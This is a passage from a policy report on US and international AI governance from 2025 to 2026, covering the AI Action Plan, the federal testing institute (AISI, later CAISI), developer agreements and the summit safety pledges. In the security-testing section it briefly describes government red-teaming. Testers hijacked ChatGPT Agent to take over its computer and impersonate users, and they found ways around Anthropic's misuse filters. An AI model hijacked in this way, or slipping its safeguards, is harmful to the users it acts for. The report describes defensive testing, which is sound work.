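The third reason was ideological bias. The 2024 Republican platform claimed that Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump's own order called for systems free from "engineered social agendas". The Philadelphia Inquirer replied that Biden's order did not restrict free speech, although it did tell agencies to guard against discriminatory uses of AI. Trump could have removed those provisions without ending the reporting duty, which was separate and mainly concerned weapons, cyberattacks and the security of models.

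Alondra Nelson, a former head of Biden's science office, called the decision a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" and argued that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. Givens said Biden's order had built on themes from Trump's first term. Even supporters of Trump had trouble saying what harm the order did. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, complained about its length but would not say which part was harmful, and said he strongly agreed with some of it.

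### The AI Action Plan

The White House released the replacement policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the 23-page plan to the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan presents the goals as a way to win a "race to achieve global dominance".

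The plan is a set of recommendations to federal agencies and contains no new reporting duty for developers. It includes more safety work than its language about racing might suggest. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, would lead this work with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also recommends that agencies recruit leading AI researchers.

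| Activity | Under Biden | In the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Mandatory above a computing threshold | No duty to report |
| Government tests of American frontier models | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Voluntary, led by CAISI |
| Consortium with industry | About 280 members, for work on AI safety | NIST AI Consortium, for methods of measuring AI |
| NIST's risk management framework | Referred to misinformation, diversity and climate change | NIST to remove those references |
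| Protection against theft and sabotage | Companies promised to guard model weights | Agencies to help developers resist hackers and insiders |

The purpose of the testing had narrowed. The plan's recommendations for evaluating frontier models name weapons and cyberattacks but not the evasion of human control, which Biden's order had also singled out as a danger. The plan separately proposes a research program on AI control, robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. CAISI also got work with no obvious connection to accidents or misuse, such as checking whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

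Developers could still find the tests for weapons and cyber risks useful, whatever the administration's reasons for offering them. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, welcomed the national security evaluations, the interpretability research and the focus on setting standards with industry. It said protecting against such risks should be a bipartisan priority.

The plan also gave the government a large role in bringing groups together, but on technical subjects. CAISI was to hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers could compare ways of evaluating AI, and the consortium would develop shared measurements. A proposed center for sharing information about AI security threats would serve operators of critical infrastructure. The plan did not mention the White House commitments or propose that rival developers make a new joint promise about safety.

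On biosecurity, the administration's plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". But it recommended no similar enforcement for developers whose models might help someone design a pathogen.

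## The federal testing institute and its work with developers

The federal testing institute began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office inside the standards agency NIST. For several months before July 2025, many observers expected the administration to close it, but that July the Action Plan gave it the lead on frontier models.

### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. Early access lets a company fix weaknesses before outsiders can exploit them, and continued access lets testers examine the product as customers use it, with its tools and connections to other software.

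The memoranda also covered joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not mention a minimum testing period or any test result that would delay a release.

NIST presented the tests as building on Biden's executive order and the White House commitments. The commitments had not specified who the outside testers would be, but two of the companies now had a named tester.

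Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into a partnership in which government testers got access to its models at several stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than a year of tests of what its models could do in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and other areas of national security.

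Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that after the 2024 election, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were pressing lawmakers to fund the institute and make it permanent. Companies rarely lobby for an examiner they consider a burden, so this is early evidence that they had their own reasons to take part. But the institute was also easy to support because it could not block a product.

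### Threatened layoffs and a new name

AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February 2025. NIST's director had left at the start of the year. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those on probation, which typically covers the first year in a federal job. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of AISI's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new, and concluded that it seemed "effectively done for".

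Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the layoffs would save a trivial amount of money and do immense harm to national security. Views within the administration differed, however. At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the world to adopt American standards. The Senate confirmed him on the day the layoffs were reported.

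The institute stayed open and, despite losing some staff, kept enough of them to continue testing. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described it as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. Keeping such people probably mattered more to the tests than the institute's name.

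The name changed in June 2025, when Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* sets out the new tasks. CAISI was to:

- develop guidance, tests and evaluations;
- make voluntary agreements with private developers;
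- concentrate on risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons;
- help other federal agencies evaluate AI systems;
- represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Most of this list would also have suited AISI. The work abroad is new, and CAISI now both examines American companies and advocates for them. This need not distort a test for a software flaw, but a foreign government has less reason to accept CAISI's assurance that an American model is safe if CAISI is also lobbying it to relax its rules.

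Some supporters of AI safety were relieved. In February, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the threatened layoffs "a gift to China". In June, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted him welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson thought the remaining problem was resources and authority, and he turned out to be largely right.

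### The consortium

NIST also ran a much larger body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which companies, universities and other organizations helped develop guidelines and measurement standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, according to Meyer, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. Members contributed expertise, and the separate memoranda governed access to unreleased models.

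In March 2025, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to a Wired report cited in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025). NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The instruction's wording closely follows Trump's January order on AI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) describes how the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners by April.

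The effect of this on the members' work is hard to judge because almost nobody outside the consortium knew what that work was. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted in May 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since founding it. This practice began under Biden, so the 2025 reversal can explain at most why it continued.

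On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The consortium had grown from about 200 organizations to more than 280. Existing members could stay without reapplying if they signed an amendment accepting the changes. NIST said the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology.

The six task groups are less of a break with the past than this description implies. Their subjects are:

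- draft standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements;
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI;
- gaps in the science of evaluation;
- misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and other flaws of language models, studied with an intelligence research agency;
- standard templates for documenting data and models;
- chemical and biological security.

Misinformation still appears here, even though the Action Plan had directed NIST to delete the word from its risk framework. NIST also said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so that group's work had stopped at some point. This was probably the most damaging interruption for frontier developers, because they had promised to test for chemical and biological dangers and could not easily study them alone.

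### Security tests in 2025

CAISI kept testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while officials were changing its purpose. Its best-documented test was of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and they then attacked the released version.

The team found two weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the AI agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless, but they then combined the weaknesses with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem at once, and OpenAI says it fixed it within one business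 day.

The test required expertise in both ordinary software security and the peculiar ways language models fail, and OpenAI credited CAISI with both. But finding the flaws does not seem to have required classified information, so a good private security firm might have found them too. OpenAI describes the successful attack as one on the released system, which customers were already using, so in this case access after release proved at least as important as access before it.

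CAISI and the British institute tested the filters Anthropic uses to detect attempts to get dangerous help from its models. They examined several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, continued testing afterwards, and found various ways around them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only one attack of that type.

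The two companies gave the testers unusually deep access. Anthropic provided versions of its models without protections, descriptions of how its safeguards worked, and the scores its filters assigned during the tests. Its staff were in daily contact with the testers at critical times. OpenAI gave the British institute similar help with a separate project on biological misuse, which produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

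OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts and had an interest in describing successes, so we cannot tell from them how often a test found nothing or how often a company declined to act on a finding. The testers did support the accounts in general terms. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the companies had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's research. The UK AI Security Institute, as the British body had been called since February 2025, also welcomed the companies' accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both published on 12 September, so the announcement was evidently coordinated.

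NIST said the tests were meant to protect the private sector from malicious cyber actors and other security risks. A year earlier, it had spoken of advancing the science of AI safety. The companies were doing much the same work under both descriptions, which is some evidence that they had not cooperated mainly to please the Biden administration.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST did not say which terms had changed,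 but its two announcements differ in several ways.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Stated subject | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security risks, AI security and international competition |
| Testers | AISI, with feedback planned alongside Britain | CAISI, joined by experts from other federal agencies |
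| Conditions | Not described | Classified settings possible; models often supplied with weaker or no safeguards |
| Company's duty to follow advice | None | None; improvements are voluntary |

xAI is the most interesting addition. It had stayed out of both the White House commitments and the consortium, so under Biden it had been the clearest case of a frontier developer that let others do the cooperating. Meta is missing from both announcements, although it had signed the White House commitments and joined the consortium.

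NIST also disclosed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, a lot for such a small office. The total does not show how thorough the tests were, how many took place before release, or how NIST divided its attention among the companies.

The timing makes it difficult to attribute the agreements to any one cause. Officials were alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the day before the announcement, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight of frontier models. Google, Microsoft and xAI may have wanted CAISI's help because models were becoming more dangerous, or they may have wanted to show goodwill before officials imposed binding rules.

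Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the agreements. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's general website. The department gave no reason. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connected the deletion to a "knife fight" over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials sympathetic to the industry. In July, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

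### Money, directors and publication

CAISI had little money for this work. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

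The difference seems to show in the results. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and the related Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found others that the companies kept confidential, especially if the tests were classified. The British advantage is not guaranteed, since in September 2026 eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that British testers had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

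CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher, four days after he became director. Officials acted after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

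In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the pause would last while agencies carried out the new Executive Order 14409, which assigned the design of classified cyber tests to other departments. Officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy is sensible for some findings, because a detailed account of what a model can do may also help an attacker choose which model to use. But that doesn't justify withholding every report, since the institute could have published general results without the dangerous details.

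Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned businesses about insecure models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the lost directors, the deleted documents and the blocked reports. The pause was not total, since Khanna's letter cites a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and the British institute published in July. Still, the Associated Press article carried by ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

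By then the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

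### Narrower, or weaker?

In a favorable account of these two years, the administration narrowed the institute's mission but brought more companies into its testing. The evidence that more companies took part is strong, since the number of developers with agreements rose from two when Biden left office to five by May 2026.

The narrowing is less clear than the official language suggests. By OpenAI's account, its tests with the institute had concentrated on cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks for more than a year, including the last months of the Biden administration. The institute's tests were already largely about security when officials removed "safety" from its name. Research on less immediate dangers, such as models that evade human control, may have suffered, but Christiano's continued presence suggests that the institute hadn't abandoned the subject.

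The argument that CAISI is weaker rests mostly on what happens after a test. Officials and companies have no legal obligation to act on its findings. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved in these decisions, even though it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline. The White House also did not name CAISI among the agencies behind Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

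The institute's independence is harder to judge because it never had much. It has always been part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president appoints, and Congress has never defined the institute's duties in law. Still, it is a bad sign that the White House removed Burns as head of a technical body over his past employer. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because it was giving CAISI unprotected models and the designs of its safeguards while another part of the government had declared the company a supply chain risk. A developer that expects officials to use its test results against it will eventually share less with them.

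So far there is no sign that any of the five has withdrawn. OpenAI has asked for a stronger institute, arguing in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI also had commercial reasons, since this was part of its case for one national set of rules in place of separate state laws. In Congress, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million.

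On balance, the institute has become more useful to the companies it tests, but less so to everyone else. A developer still gets its own results and can fix the problems testers find. Its rivals, however, need to know that it has taken the tests seriously, and an anonymous count of evaluations gives them very little evidence of that.

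## The Paris summit and the Seoul safety pledges

A developer's rivals learn little from confidential government tests but can learn more from its safety framework, a published plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Ten of them had promised at an international summit in May 2024 to do so, and the deadline fell three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order.

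### A summit as a deadline

The summits began in November 2023, when the British government invited other governments and leading AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the most severe risks of advanced AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says one original aim of the series was to give companies a place to present their frameworks and improve them. Regular summits also made it easier to follow up, because governments could announce companies' promises at one summit and expect the companies to keep them by the next.

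At the second summit, in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists all the large American developers, including xAI, and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates.

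According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and give specific examples;
3. explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds, including by protecting model weights;
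4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The fourth promise went well beyond the White House commitments, which included no test result that would require a company to hold a model back. But it did not commit the companies to joint restraint. Each company chose its own thresholds, tested its own models and judged whether its precautions were good enough, and no company had to stop because a rival's model had become dangerous. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

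Governments were supposed to narrow this freedom. Companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds "as appropriate" from their home governments, which for most of the leading developers meant the US government. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds.

The signers also affirmed a list of current best practices, from red-teaming to research on society's greatest challenges. The list matches the eight White House commitments almost item by item. xAI had never signed those commitments, but in Seoul it accepted a version of all eight at the invitation of two foreign governments. This suggests that governments other than the US could also bring developers together.

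As in Washington, some supporters saw the pledge as a step toward law. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. A company that signed in May 2024 could reasonably expect binding rules to follow, but by the time its framework was due, such rules were much less likely in the United States.

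### France widens the agenda

The summits were already moving away from severe risks before Trump's election. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that South Korea had dropped "safety" from its summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core themes. A French government commission had also called existential risks from AI hypothetical. France then named its event the AI Action Summit, so the 2025 reversal can't explain the shift.

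Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations for the summit. She defended the wider agenda by arguing that AI was already affecting jobs, energy use and access to technology, while she saw no evidence yet that a system could escape human control. She also thought companies had already made plenty of commitments. The organisers wanted to make these compatible with one another and with regulation rather than ask for more.

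That position is reasonable if companies are keeping their earlier promises, but somebody has to check whether they are. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund. Companies' safety frameworks had no comparable place on the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh says participating organisations hastily arranged to present them in hotels around Paris.

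The summit's declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has a similar balance. Its priorities include wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI projects, and the signers welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use. The declaration's only clause on the Seoul commitments is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". It sets no shared thresholds, doesn't list which companies had published a framework, and gives no new deadline for those that hadn't.

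Opinions of the summit's shift away from safety differed sharply. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. She was confident that important safety discussions were taking place even if the official results showed no progress. Bengio told Axios that the summit had missed its chance to take major risks seriously. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed the change. According to the article, officials had adopted "AI safety" as a malleable term because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them.

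Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He asked that the next one concentrate on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. He welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help outside evaluators measure the dangers. Anthropic had published its own framework in September 2023, so stricter checks would have been less of a burden for it than for a rival without one. His complaint was still accurate, because the governments in Paris had not asked the companies for any accounting.

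### Two refusals to sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*Remarks*, 2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs. He warned that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit established companies, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms.

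He did not say why his government would not sign, and the Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to explain. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions widespread speculation that the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. He also cites a report in The Times that American officials had insisted the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the United Nations but not existential risk. If the report is right, the hosts conceded only on existential risk, which they had little wish to include anyway.

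The British government gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing. It told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. It had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation that July in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain still meant to legislate on AI.

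Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a British trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help companies keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington. The national security objection fits what Britain did later that week with its testing institute, but it also gave Britain a convenient way to avoid siding with France against a new American president.

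The declaration placed no duties on developers, so neither refusal to sign it released a company from any obligation. Vance's speech probably mattered more to developers, because an American company could conclude from it that its government would not ask for its safety framework.

### Who published

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed all sixteen signers after the 10 February deadline and reported on 19 February that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

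Those grades are one organisation's opinion of quality, and it is easier to establish which companies had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Two of them, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, were not among the original sixteen. METR also recorded which elements each framework contained, and three of these elements correspond to the core of the Seoul promise.

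| Original signers | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No framework listed | No framework listed | No framework listed |

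Six signers had received an F in February, and six, probably the same ones, had no framework in December. If so, ten companies had published something within days of the deadline. Six of them had fulfilled the whole promise, according to the Midas Project, and four, including Meta and xAI, had fulfilled part of it.

xAI was late by any standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still described its framework as a draft in July, five months after the deadline. A finished version appears on METR's list in December.

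Inflection's absence is the most awkward because its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul announcement that he looked forward to discussing the company's framework alongside others in France.

The US policy reversal is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks, because four of the six companies are based outside the United States. South Korea, Samsung's home country, co-hosted the summit where the company signed, and France, Mistral's home country, hosted the one where its framework was due. The wording of the Seoul pledges may be a better explanation. They covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind could argue that it had nothing to report. All six American companies usually counted as frontier developers published frameworks, although xAI did not finish its own until the second half of 2025.

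METR recorded whether a framework contained a provision, not how strict it was, so a yes in the table doesn't mean much on its own. Meta, for example, promised one set of security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google was openly describing a collective action problem, and its condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which no company's promise depended on anyone else's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

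### What the deadline achieved

Meta released its first framework and Google released a revised one in the week before the Paris summit, about two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. On 7 February, the British government also added more signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four organisations that joined after May 2024.

The two rivals probably finished these documents in the same week because of the deadline, even though the American government had lost interest and the French government wasn't collecting the results. Britain and South Korea had set the deadline, so Trump could not cancel it, and outside groups such as the Midas Project were ready to check companies against a list.

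A framework published in February 2025 is weak evidence of how companies behave without federal support. Large companies need months to agree on a document like this, so most of the work was probably done before the inauguration. Holding back a finished framework would have saved almost no effort and attracted bad publicity.

If the six companies with an F in February are the same six without a framework in December, then no signer that missed the deadline entirely produced a framework in the next ten months, and none had been given a new deadline. xAI finished its draft in August, but by then the European Union's new code of practice had given it another reason to, because the code called for such frameworks.

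This fits the view that governments help by bringing companies together around a deadline better than the view that companies would have published anyway. It fits less well with the view that the threat of regulation led companies to publish, because the threat of federal rules had largely gone by early February and companies still published. But with so few companies and only one deadline, any of these explanations could still be right.

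### New names for the testing institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

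Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true if the institute had done little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle (2025) gave Parliament the same account ten days later, writing that the new name better reflected the institute's focus. The American institute made a similar change to its name in June, also shortened its list of risks, and kept testing the same companies' models.

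On the day of the renaming, the British government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. Britain was therefore seeking a business partnership with a company whose models its institute tested. Nothing suggests that this softened the tests, but the government now had two different interests in Anthropic's success.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept its name for longer. Nine countries and the European Union had founded it in San Francisco in November 2024, and it described its purpose as a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations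 driven forward* reports that Britain became its coordinator. The United States, which had chaired the network in early 2025, remained a member.

The network's usefulness to developers depends on whether its members test models in comparable ways, so that a result from London can be used in Washington or Tokyo. The members seem to have kept most of their technical cooperation after dropping the word "safety" from the network's name, and they have made some progress on comparable testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice document, which it completed around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The document covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and elicit a model's best performance. It complements guidance from NIST, so American standards work was still contributing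 to the network.

### The Delhi pledges

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. This time the United States endorsed the final declaration, and so did China. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers, and the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later reported 91. The declaration was non-binding and had little detail, which presumably made it easier for the United States to accept. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

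The companies made a new joint promise, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signers, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help officials understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially those of the Global South.

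Neither pledge deals directly with severe risks. Better testing in other languages could reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi, though the stated aim was to make models more reliable and accessible. Some companies had to do very little to meet the first pledge. Anthropic, for example, had been releasing data on how people use its models since it launched its Economic Index in the week of the Paris summit.

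Nolan quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Nolan also quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said that discussions in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control had been more urgent than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

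The seven large developers at Delhi had all signed the Seoul commitments too. They were still willing to sign a common text when a government drafted one and set a date, even without encouragement from Washington. The subject depended on the host's priorities. India's were jobs and languages, and it did not ask the companies what they had done about their Seoul commitments.

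## What developers did with their existing safety promises

There are no official checks on the promises developers made in 2023 and 2024, so most of the evidence comes from academics and campaign groups, who score companies largely on what they publish. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its promises without reporting it.

### Compliance at the end of 2024

The best baseline is the study by Wang and colleagues, because it covers all sixteen signers of the White House commitments and stops at 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models or publishes its safety evaluations. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator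 pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest.

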